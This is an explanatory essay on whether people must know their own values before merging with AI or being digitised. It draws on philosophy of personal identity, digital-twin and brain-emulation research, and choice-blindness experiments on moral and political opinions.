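# Must people know their own values before merging with AI, and which values survive being digitised?

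## What it means to know one's values, merge with AI and be digitised

"Merging with AI" is a loose term for arrangements, some on sale and some imaginary, in which a digital system takes over part of what a person's mind does. The narrower term *integration* covers any lasting arrangement in which a digital system, inside or outside the skull, does part of a person's remembering, choosing or wanting. To *digitise* a person is to use their answers, their writings or a scan of their brain to make a system that can respond in their place. Some philosophers hold that people should know what they are and what they value before agreeing to integration or digitisation. Others reply that nobody has such knowledge, or that people can gain it along the way.

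### Values, preferences and motives

Marta, an invented example, is fifty-four and says health matters more to her than anything else. She has cancelled three check-ups in two years. She drives the six hundred metres to the shop, eats mostly takeaways and hasn't used her swimming pass since January. Some evenings she visits her father, who is ill and does not like to eat alone.

A *value* is something a person treats as worth wanting or protecting, which guides many of their choices and which they would defend with reasons. A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another in a given choice. If Marta prefers driving to walking on Tuesday, she may be expressing a value, or it may just be raining. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises AI research that treats values and preferences as interchangeable. It calls preference a "thin" concept,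 meaning that a preference orders two options without showing why. The ordering itself can mean a disposition to choose one option, a greater liking for it, or a considered judgement that it is better. The paper classes health as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. On its account, people construct preferences from such concepts rather than having a complete list already in mind.

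A *motive* is whatever moves a person to act on a particular occasion. Marta cancels her check-ups because she is afraid of what the doctor will find. She would not defend that fear as a guide to living, so it is not one of her values, but it explains the cancellations better than any of her values does. The fear may even come from caring about her health, since someone indifferent to it would have less to fear. The reasons people give are distinct from both their motives and their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that on some psychological theories, reasons do not typically cause what people do, though they can still justify it. If Marta says that work was busy that week, this might justify a cancellation even if it played no part in her decision.

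*Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) describes two accounts of valuing that give opposite answers about whether someone like Marta values health at all. Its example is Barak, whose depression has worn away nearly everything that valuing a partnership normally involves. He makes no effort to settle quarrels, feels little when his partner does well or badly, and gives her needs no special weight in his decisions. He still says, sincerely, that he values the partnership. On the "surface-account", valuing something consists in having enough of those dispositions to act, feel and deliberate, so Barak no longer values the partnership. On the "layer-account", valuing consists in a mental state that represents the thing as valuable, and the dispositions are only its usual effects, so he may value the partnership as much as ever. One could object that the depression merely masks dispositions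 Barak still has. Jahn and Beck answer that being disposed to care for a partner when not depressed differs from being disposed to care for her, and that Barak has lost the second disposition. They concede that people can dispute which dispositions matter.

They list health among the things both accounts apply to. If a value must guide choices and its owner must also be ready to defend it, health is a borderline case of a value for Marta. Many people would bring values like this to a digital system, and an engineer who wanted to transfer Marta's would have to decide whether to copy what she says or what she does.

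### What Marta says, what she does and what she endorses

What people say about their values is the easiest evidence to collect. Marta is sincere, and she would list "health" first on a questionnaire, but her answer would record only her opinion of her values. That opinion can fall well short of *self-knowledge*, which here means a person's accurate grasp of their own values and motives.

Conduct looks more solid. Economists speak of "revealed preferences", which an observer reads off from what people choose. Machine-learning researchers who do the same usually allow for mistakes with a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice $c$ is

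$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

$\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the utility the person can expect from the choice, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the best option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best. Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $U$ leaves every probability unchanged. An analyst who fitted this model to Marta's two-year record would probably conclude that she ranks comfort above health, but the record is equally consistent with her wanting health and reliably acting against it.

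The data can't rule out the second Marta, however perverse she sounds. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) makes the general point that preferences and irrationalities together produce behaviour, so nobody can recover the preferences from the behaviour without adding "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which lets an observer give more weight to choices that followed long thought. Behaviour is also limited as evidence because, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), revealed preferences are reliable only for choices that people meet in real life. Marta has never had to choose between a year of hard treatment and a year with her father, and her shopping habits don't help an observer guess which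 she would prefer.

The remaining source is *endorsement*, a person's acceptance, after reflection, of a value as their own. Suppose Marta spends a weekend discussing the question with a friend who knows about the check-ups. She concludes that she most wants to be there for her father, and that health had seemed to come first because she cannot look after him from a hospital bed. Her earlier statements suggested that she valued health most, her conduct suggested comfort, and her reflection now suggests family.

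Reflection doesn't settle the matter, because a weekend with a different friend might have led to a different conclusion, and people are good at reaching flattering ones. A forum post, *conditional revealed preference*, proposes that a claim about someone's actual values, whatever its source, should predict what they would do in substantially different situations, with other information or other expectations of the people around them. If Marta is right about her father, then news that her own heart may soon stop her from caring for him should get her to the clinic within days, whereas the news should move her less if she values comfort.

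### Four forms of integration, and which of them exist

The forms differ in how much of the person the system stands in for. An outside assistant or agent stands in for the least. An assistant is a program that keeps someone's appointments and drafts their letters, while an agent books and pays for things without asking each time. Companies sell both in 2026. Marta could have one rebook her check-up, and if she let it run her calendar for ten years, it would make many small choices for her without any surgery.

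Brain implants exist too, mostly in patients. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reported in November 2026 that Neuralink says it has permission from the US regulator for a pivotal trial, a late-stage test whose results can support an application to sell a device. The company reports more than thirty participants so far, and its implant is still investigational. Flexible threads record activity in the brain, and software turns the signals that go with intended movements into commands for a computer. A paralysed person who types this way decides what to type much as before. The device does none of the remembering, choosing or wanting, so strictly speaking it hardly counts as integration. This reasoning does not extend to implants that send current into the brain, which doctors have used for decades.

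A replica made from data goes further, since it answers in the person's place. The usual kind is a *digital twin*, a language model given data about one person so that it answers as they would. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a common method. A respondent completes a long survey, and researchers give the transcript to a language model and ask it to predict the respondent's other answers, which they have held back. Such twins exist in 2026, though how good they are is in dispute. One reason for doubt is the language model itself. Developers tune language models on people's rankings of rival answers, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that this substitutes preferences for values and treats those preferences as uniform and unchanging. A twin of Marta made from such a model starts from other people's rankings.

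The deepest form is an *emulation*, a hypothetical program that reproduces the working of one scanned brain closely enough to think and act as its owner did. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulations, which match a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail, from simulations, which only match the outputs.

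No human brain emulation exists, and researchers are far from building one. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and that researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Work on flies is much further along. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that in March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have connected a complete fruit-fly brain emulation, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. The brain model is based on a 2024 paper. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that this paper gave every neuron identical settings and took the strength of each connection from the wiring diagram, scaled by a single constant. A wiring diagram counts the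 connections between neurons but omits how strong and how slow each synapse is and the electrical character of each cell. Mineault, writing in September about a later craze for virtual flies, concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Asimov Press' optimistic *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts a human emulation in the next few decades but rules out one in the next few years.

The forms overlap. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), the standard philosophical treatment of moving a mind to a computer, describes a "gradual" method in which tiny devices replace neurons one at a time, so an implant eventually becomes an emulation. It also describes "reconstructive" uploading, in which a superintelligent AI rebuilds a mind from video, writings, medical data and other people's testimony. The result would be a replica made from data but with the depth of an emulation. Whether any such system would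 be conscious, and whether it would be the same person, are separate questions from what happens to the person's values.

### Four things "the values survive" can mean

A *digital counterpart* is any digital system that someone builds from a particular person or sets to act in their place. Its *fidelity* is how closely its answers, choices or reasons match those of that person. People who say that Marta's values survive in such a system could mean any of four things:

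- **Same answers.** Asked what Marta would be asked, it replies as she would.
- **Same weighing.** It gives the considerations for and against the importance that she gives them.
- **Same endorsement.** After reflection, it would accept the values that she would accept.
- **Still governing a life.** Somebody's days actually go differently because of those values.

A person's digital twin can give the same answers as the person but weigh concepts quite differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three steps: a person evaluates each option under several concepts, combines the evaluations into a ranking as far as they can, and then decides. Suppose Marta gets a job offer that scores +2 for money, −1 for health because of the long drive, and −1 for time with her father. A second offer has the same pay and the same drive, but the office is next door to her father's flat, so it scores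 +1 for time with him. Each offer's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight Marta gives that concept. Her digital twin has survey answers from her saying that health comes first, but it behaves as if it used other weights.

| | Weight on money | Weight on health | Weight on father | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 (refuses) | +4 (accepts) |
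| Her twin | 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 (refuses) | −1 (refuses) |

The twin would get full marks on a survey that asked only about the first job, even though it refused the job for reasons that were not Marta's. It relied on what she had said about health, which was wrong. The arithmetic in this example is simplified, since real people often cannot put their values on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow the middle step to leave some options unranked, as when someone must choose between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom.

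*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) attributes the mismatch to reducing a person's lived experience to a few words, which can call up other traits that usually go with them. For example, a model given "Health comes first" may portray the person as a runner who goes to bed early. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns, based on its own tests, that a good average score can hide this problem, because a model can get one by predicting what people in general would say. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) likewise found that twins' judgements of fairness were close to the human average but varied less than people's do.

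Zanichelli and colleagues give a starker case, a language model trained on someone's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Their standard is stricter than "same weighing" because it also requires the same internal causes. A program quite unlike a brain might still give Marta's father three times the weight of her salary, and so meet only the weaker standard.

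Endorsement also has to be judged over time. Suppose an improved twin weighs everything as Marta does today. Next year, the company behind it changes the underlying model, and the weight it gives her father drops from 3 to 2. This is *value drift*, a change in the values of a person, a copy or a population that nobody chose on reflection. A harder case is a counterpart that aims at Marta's *idealised values*, those she would hold if she knew more, thought longer and reasoned better. It might reject something she endorses now, and it is unclear whether that would be a failure of survival or an improvement she would thank it for.

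A twin in a research archive could do well on all of this without affecting anyone's life. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* notes that twins answer without bodily stakes or motivational pressure. Marta's twin, for example, does not get tired on the drive. Marta's values govern a life when she acts on them, or when an agent spends her money as she would want. They could also do so without a digital system, if her daughter took over the visits.

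### Three questions for any case

Whether someone is considering an implant, answering a researcher's survey or handing an agent their bank details, there are three things to ask.

1. What did the person have to know about their own values beforehand? Marta could let an assistant book a dentist without having settled anything about herself. A twin that will speak for her when she cannot speak is more demanding, because no one will be there to correct it.
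2. What could the digital system do to their values? It might leave them alone, strengthen one at the expense of another, or cause drift that the person never notices.
3. Which values came across, and in which of the four senses? "Her values survived" can be true of the answers and false of everything else.

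## The choice to buy a brain upgrade called Merge

Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, imagines a clinic called the Center for Mind Design, where customers choose brain upgrades from a menu. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) sets the story in 2045. One upgrade, Human Calculator, gives customers the mathematical abilities of a savant, and another, Zen Garden, gives them the meditative states of a Zen master. If clinical trials go well, the clinic will soon sell Merge, a package that gradually augments all of a customer's mental functions and transfers them to the cloud over five years. Turner and Schneider discuss unequal access, hacking and pressure from employers, but their main question is whether anyone should buy Merge even if the upgrades are medically safe and nobody abuses them.

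Their argument against buying it in ignorance has six steps:

1. Every person has *essential properties*, the features without which that person would no longer exist.
2. Merge changes so much of the brain and mind that it might remove one of them.
3. If it did, the customer would cease to exist, and somebody else would enjoy the upgraded mind.
4. Customers want the longer life and the higher intelligence for themselves, so they have no reason to buy an upgrade that ends them. Doing so knowingly would be tantamount to suicide.
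5. Customers who do not know their essential properties cannot tell whether Merge would remove one.
6. So customers should know their essential properties before they buy.

The move from step 5 to step 6 needs some support, because people often risk their lives without knowing how things will turn out. A patient agrees to an operation when the surgeon can say how often patients die from it. Nobody can give such a figure for Merge, and Turner and Schneider doubt that anyone ever could. The mind in the cloud would have the customer's memories and would sincerely report having survived, whether or not it was the same person, so a follow-up survey could not establish how many customers had survived.

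Step 6 requires people to know what they are. Marta, the invented woman who ranks health first and skips her check-ups, could meet this requirement by establishing that she is a brain, or a soul, and still be wrong about what she values. The argument needs a seventh step to require that people know their values, namely that a person's character and values are among their essential properties.

Even then, customers might not need to know what their values are if a clinic could guarantee to leave every one unchanged. Merge can't come with that guarantee, because it augments the mind as well as moving it. Someone has to decide whether removing Marta's fear of doctors would be a repair or a loss, and she can hardly decide that without some idea of what she cares about.

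### Whether people think their values make them who they are

Psychologists have tested how far ordinary people accept the seventh step. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five online experiments with American participants. In the first, 148 people each read one of five versions of a story about Jim, an accountant whose doctors replace damaged parts of his brain after a car crash. They then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when Jim thought and acted as before, and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects. It was 3.7 in each of two versions, one where he had lost his memories and one where he had lost all his desires. When he had lost his moral conscience, it was 4.8. The neutral point was 4, so even this last group only leaned towards saying that the patient was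 no longer Jim.

In two further experiments, people rated how much a change would alter who someone is, from 0% (not at all) to 100% (completely). In one, 209 people rated pills that would each remove one of 62 traits. In the other, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated 56 ways the friend might have changed.

| What changes | Pill | Old friend |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 60.7% | 62.3% |
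| Personality | 51.8% | 45.3% |
| Basic cognition | not included | 38.1% |
| Memories | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Perception | 37.7% | 29.7% |

The remaining two experiments used supernatural stories. When 318 people judged what a soul would take into a new body, moral traits averaged 4.73 out of 7, memories 4.21 and bodily traits 2.19. Another 118 people saw pairs of traits, one moral and one not, and chose which was more likely to survive reincarnation. They picked honesty in 89% of the pairs that included it, intelligence in 38% and messiness in 6%. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report a successful replication.

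The ratings for single traits show that "values" is too broad a word for what participants cared about. A pill that removed empathy for the suffering of others scored 64.3%, compared with 43.8% for one that removed the desire to eat healthily and 35.5% for one that removed the wish to be a doctor. On these figures, most people would think Marta much the same woman if she lost her concern for her health, but they would be less sure if she stopped caring that her father was ill.

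Participants may also have meant something weaker than the seventh step requires. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that Jim without a conscience is unlike his old self but is still Jim, with the same debts and passport. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tried to answer this objection by asking about obligations, which people owe to a particular person however much that person has changed. They asked 290 participants to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone they loved, and that doctors could save only one of them. When both patients had lost their moral conscience, 23% of participants said they would save neither, compared with 5% when both had lost their memories and 7% when neither mind had changed.

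The result is suggestive, but someone might refuse to save a man without a conscience even if they had no doubt about who he was. A second experiment, in which 288 people made a choice about home care, did not reproduce the main finding. Participants' ratings of whether the patient was still their loved one hardly differed between the three conditions, and Everett and colleagues could not explain why.

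A survey of intuitions can't establish what a person is, and Strohminger and Nichols say they aimed to find out what people believe. These intuitions may also be biased. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), a replication, found that people rate changes for the better as closer to someone's true self (6.81) than changes for the worse (5.23). A clinic that advertised Merge as making people kinder could expect customers to feel that they would still be themselves afterwards, regardless of its actual effects.

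The seventh step becomes more plausible if it concerns a looser kind of identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Rebecca Chan's distinction between being the same person in the strict, metaphysical sense and having the same practical identity, which means having the same core preferences, life goals and ways of navigating the world. If Merge replaced Marta's goals, she would not literally die, but the person whose interests she had in mind when she signed the contract would no longer be there to benefit.

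### Four theories of what a person is

Turner and Schneider list four approaches to personal identity. Customers would get quite different advice about Merge depending on which approach they accepted.

*Brain-based materialism* holds that a person is the material they are made of, and that thinking depends on the brain and cannot transfer to anything else. Merge replaces brain tissue with artificial parts, so on this theory it kills the customer at some point in the five years. Schneider calls this "brain drain" in an interview with Horgan, *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* Nobody knows how much tissue a person can lose before they die in this way.

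According to *dualist theories*, a person continues to exist as long as something immaterial, such as a soul, does. A customer who believes this needs a reason to think the soul would stay with the upgraded brain and body, and it is hard to see what evidence the clinic could offer.

*Psychological theories* are the most favourable to Merge among those that treat survival as a real question. In the continuity version, people survive by inheriting their own earlier memories, beliefs and dispositions, so Merge might preserve a customer if it carried these over, but might not if it radically altered them. In narrative versions, people must also be able to connect their experiences into a story of their life. A customer whose memories all reached the cloud could still fail this test if they could no longer connect those memories into a story.

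Copying causes trouble for psychological theories. Once a mind is in the cloud, the clinic could run it on two servers, and both resulting people would continue the customer's psychology equally well. They can't both be the customer, because two things that are each identical to a third must be identical to each other. Defenders usually reply that psychological continuity preserves a person only when there is no second copy. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, calls this arbitrary, since the second copying has no effect on the first. He adds that under this rule, if Martians secretly did a harmless scan of his brain and ran the result on a computer, he would cease to exist in mid-sentence without anyone noticing.

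Supporters of merging often reply that the mind is a program and can run on any suitable machine. Turner and Schneider answer that a program is an abstract list of instructions, like an equation, whereas minds exist in time and make things happen. This seems too quick, because a running program also exists in time and makes things happen, and a supporter could say that a mind is a running program. But then the software comparison no longer settles whether the customer survives, because two computers can run the same program separately.

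The fourth approach is the *No Self View*, which Turner and Schneider associate with Nietzsche, Hume and the Buddha. On this view, there is no underlying self for Merge to destroy, so a customer can decide on other grounds, such as how much happiness or suffering the upgraded being would cause.

### Buying without knowing which theory is right

Turner and Schneider do not choose between the theories of identity, but they make three suggestions for people who have to decide anyway. The first is to keep survival separate from consciousness, since a mind in the cloud might be conscious without being the customer. (Whether artificial parts can support consciousness at all is also disputed.) The second is "metaphysical humility", which means treating any confident claim about transferring a mind with suspicion because the theories disagree so much. The third is regulation by an agency such as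 the US Food and Drug Administration, which would require sellers to disclose the controversy over identity, as drug companies disclose side effects. They would add counselling modelled on genetic testing, for which many American medical centres require patients to discuss the pros and cons with a counsellor beforehand and the results afterwards.

These suggestions fit awkwardly with step 6. If philosophers have argued about essential properties for centuries without agreeing, no customer will know theirs by 2045, and a rule that they must know first amounts to a ban. But a customer could follow Turner and Schneider's practical advice without knowing whether they are a brain or a pattern of memories. Turner and Schneider recommend upgrades that preserve a person's psychology and leave the brain tissue in place, because they consider these the safest choice while the theories remain in dispute.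 An implant that worked alongside an intact brain might qualify if it did not change the person too radically, but Merge would not.

How much caution makes sense also depends on what the customer has to lose. Schneider told Horgan that she would stick to slow, biological enhancements to be safe, but might take a chance on some chips if a brain tumour were going to kill her within a month.

### Parfit on what matters in survival

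Step 4 assumes that customers should care whether they themselves will exist afterwards. Derek Parfit denied this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the case where the clinic runs a customer's mind on two servers, a psychological theorist would have said that she survived if only one server had worked. With both working, she apparently has not survived, although each of the two resulting people has everything the single survivor would have had. Parfit thought it absurd to regard a double success as a failure. He concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not identity. Everett and colleagues explain that connectedness comes in degrees and includes attitudes, dispositions and preferences as well as memories.

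If Parfit is right, a customer should ask the clinic how much of her psychology will carry on, rather than "Will it still be me?" This makes her values more relevant than they were in the original argument. A Merge that kept all of Marta's memories but dropped her attachment to her father would preserve much of her, but perhaps not the part she would most want to keep. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will change him. The Russian tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

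Many people will not find Parfit's conclusion consoling. Someone who wants to see her granddaughter grow up wants to be there herself, and it may not comfort her that a successor with strong psychological connections to her will attend the graduation. Schneider cares about identity too, and told Horgan that she would gladly accept all sorts of enhancements if she knew that she would still be herself. But she also said that after hundreds of years she might upgrade knowing that it could end her, leaving a "descendant" to go on. That is much closer to Parfit's view, and it suggests that the importance of identity can vary with how much of a life someone has already had.

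### Values that change along the way

Even a customer who learned exactly what she values would not know whether to buy Merge, if the philosopher L. A. Paul is right. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, asks the reader to imagine that Dracula offers to make them a vampire. Friends who have accepted are delighted and say that one has to become a vampire to understand its value. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if nobody can know what it is like until they have had it and it changes what they care about. Her real-life examples include having a child and joining the military. Someone facing such an experience cannot choose by imagining the life ahead of them, because they know neither what that life will be like nor what they will want once they are living it.

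Merge looks like as clear a case of a transformative experience as any. Asking earlier customers about it has the same problem as asking Paul's vampires about being a vampire. Dracula's bite may have altered the desires that make the vampires so enthusiastic, and Merge may have altered its customers' desires too.

Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people know beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has never eaten a yellow grape but can guess its taste fairly well from green and red ones. Looking after a much younger sibling may likewise teach someone a fair amount about being a parent. Paul replies that if it teaches them enough, parenthood will not be transformative for them. Such comparisons work worst for experiences like gaining a new sense, and some of what Merge adds could be like that.

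The five-year schedule lets a customer try a little of Merge before going further, but she could approve each month's upgrade by the standards she had that month and still finish with values that she would have rejected on the first day. Love also transforms people gradually, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Neither the first coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows changes anyone's life, yet decades later both people may have goals that they could not have imagined at the start.

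Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, offers a way to choose even so. He proposes that people treat their past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, each with its own view of the options, and combine those views using weights. In simplified form, the value of an option is

$$V = w_{\text{past}}\,u_{\text{past}} + w_{\text{present}}\,u_{\text{present}} + w_{\text{future}}\,\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{future}}]$$

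Each $u$ is how good one self judges the option to be, each $w$ is the weight that self gets, and the last term is an average over the ways the future self might turn out. Suppose Marta's past, present and future selves all rate staying as she is at 0. Her past self rates Merge at −5 and her present self rates it at −6. Surveys of earlier customers suggest a 70% chance that her future self will rate it at +8 and a 30% chance of −4, for an average of +4.4. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the total is −1.74, so she should refuse. If she moves 0.2 of the weight from her present self to her future self, the total becomes +0.34 and she should buy.

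The answer can therefore depend on the weights, which the calculation does not supply. Marta would also need to know roughly what her present self thinks, and whether the surveys apply to her, since most of the earlier customers may not have had a sick father. Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, when that estrangement is what makes these choices hard. She also objects that it assumes one self's +8 can be compared with another's −6. Pettigrew proposes a way to compare the scales, but Merge makes the comparison especially doubtful. An enlarged mind might report pleasures a hundred times greater than any Marta has known, and it isn't obvious that she should let its scores outweigh her own.

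In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard questions the idea that people change their values through a single decision made in advance. People often work towards values they don't yet have. A student might take a music course because she suspects she is missing something in classical music, though she can't yet say what. Callard thinks the student still has a reason to go, one she knows is incomplete and expects to understand better as she learns. If Callard is right, nobody needs a complete list of their values before setting out to change, and requiring one would rule out much of ordinary education.

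Her account helps the clinic less than it seems to. The student comes to value music through her own listening and practice, and she can stop at any stage if she notices that it is doing nothing for her. A customer who buys Zen Garden to become calmer has the calm installed. She could count as aspiring if the chip only made it easier for her to practise, but if Merge changed what she wanted, she would have acquired her new values passively.

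### What a customer still has to know

The demand for full self-knowledge is too strong. Nobody knows their essential properties, and experiments on introspection show that people are often wrong about their own reasons. Even a customer with a complete and accurate list of her present values would not know what she would value at the end of the five years.

Informed consent survives, and it is the only version a regulator could realistically enforce. It would be enough for an upgrade that a customer could try for a month and then have reversed, as long as the trial left her able to judge it. It is not enough for Merge, because Marta could sit through the counselling, understand all four theories and accept that nobody knows which is true, and still have no basis for saying which changes to refuse.

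She also needs to know a few values that she is not willing to trade away. She could then tell which parts of her psychology have to continue if Parfit is right, and which losses she should not accept however she weights her future selves. Everything else would stay open to change, as Callard's account requires. A person could meet this demand, though not easily. Before the weekend with her friend, Marta would have named health as one of these values and perhaps not thought to include her father.

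Knowing these values beforehand would not be enough to protect them, because a customer who reviews the contract in year three may no longer mind losing them. The young Russian foresaw this problem and gave his instructions to his wife. Marta could give her instructions to her daughter, along with the authority to halt the transfer if Marta stops visiting her father.

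## Experiments in which people defend choices they never made

Marta's instructions to her daughter will protect her only if she is right about which values she would refuse to trade away, and she can't establish that just by asking herself. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and that nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. They still knew which pair they had chosen, even though they were wrong about why.

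Experiments suggest that people can lose track of what they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had picked it. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, report that participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time. The researchers call this failure to notice a swapped choice *choice blindness*.

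Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive. Moral opinions ought to be harder to swap.

### A survey that reversed people's moral opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to fill in a survey on a clipboard. They had to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). For 81 people the statements were general principles, for example that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The other 79 rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the state should monitor email to combat terrorism. The trick worked like this:

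1. The experimenters printed reversed versions of some statements on the first page and hid them under a lightly glued slip of paper that carried the original versions.
2. The participant rated the first page, folded it over the back of the clipboard and rated the second page.
3. A patch of stronger glue on the back of the clipboard caught the slip.
4. When the participant turned back to the first page, the slip stayed behind. Their ratings were still there, but now stood beside statements that meant the opposite.
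5. The experimenter asked them to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter first summed up each position ("so you do agree that ...?").

Someone who had given an 8 to forbidding surveillance would therefore find an 8 beside permitting it.

Participants immediately noticed about a third of the reversed principles and just under half of the reversed opinions on current issues. They reported a few more when the experimenters questioned them afterwards. Overall, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Almost nobody suspected a trick, and those who noticed a problem assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

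People missed reversals of strong opinions as well as mild ones. The reversals they missed had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points, and even when they had originally answered 1 or 9, they missed 31% of the reversals. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

Hall and colleagues then gave transcripts of the explanations to three raters, who did not know the original answers. The raters unanimously judged 53% of participants to have argued clearly for the opposite of their own stated view at least once.

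### Whether the false answers last

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who briefly defend a reversed answer then go back to their old opinion. They recruited 140 people on a university campus in Sweden. Participants used a tablet to rate twelve political proposals, such as free homework help for all pupils, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm each answer, while the others also had to explain it. Anyone could press a button to change an answer. Participants rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

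In both experiments, participants left about half of the reversals uncorrected. The table gives the share of later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the line from the participant's first rating.

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed and accepted, first experiment | 73% | 41% |
| Reversed and accepted, second experiment | 67% | 47% |
| Reversed but corrected, first experiment | 10% | 10% |
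| Reversed but corrected, second experiment | 6% | 8% |
| Never touched, first experiment | 11% | 12% |
| Never touched, second experiment | 13% | 17% |

These figures probably overstate the trick's effect. People more often accepted reversals of answers they had felt unsure about, and such answers may change anyway. The software picked answers to reverse at random, so a fairer comparison is between all the reversed answers, including those people corrected, and all the untouched ones. By that comparison, a reversal shifted ratings by 12 or 13 points after a few minutes. A week later, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. This effect is modest, but it came from a single short conversation.

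Giving reasons made the effect larger. Among accepted reversals, the shift a week later was about 20 points for people who had explained the false answer and about 10 for those who had only confirmed it. How long they talked made no measurable difference.

### Replications up to 2026

Other teams have reproduced choice blindness more reliably than its after-effects. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that, straight after choosing, people came to like the swapped option more, but Strandberg and colleagues note that this effect had disappeared a week later.

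The finding that altered answers can change how people intend to vote is the clearest failure to replicate. During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' answers to put them in the opposite political camp. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and some changed their voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the same manipulation before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off. In face-to-face interviews, 56 people noticed 40% of 131 reversals. The experimenters then told them that their answers placed them on the other candidate's side, but nobody who had named a candidate switched.

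An online version completed by 3,106 people gave a similar result. Participants left 55% of the reversed answers as they were, though the online reversals were easier to miss because the software moved answers only just past the midpoint. Only 5% changed their vote, compared with 3.9% in a group whose answers were not altered, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Argentine politics was highly polarised at the time, and some of the people interviewed face to face said their feelings would never let them vote for the other party. A false answer can apparently shift someone's opinion of a policy without changing a deeper commitment. This is encouraging for Marta, who needs to be sure of only a few commitments.

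More recent studies have extended choice blindness to politics and religion. According to *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback made US voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least temporarily. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) used the method to manipulate religious attitudes in the three studies reported in *I once was blind*.

Wu ran this kind of experiment on people rating AI answers. Fifty people compared pairs of answers, and four times each, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why it was better. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a sensible account of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the rival answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. People have little at stake in such a text, and the page did not show the two answers side by side, so the 91% is weak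 evidence about how well people know their values. The result matters more for digital twins, because the models they are built on learn from ratings like these.

### People who notice and keep quiet

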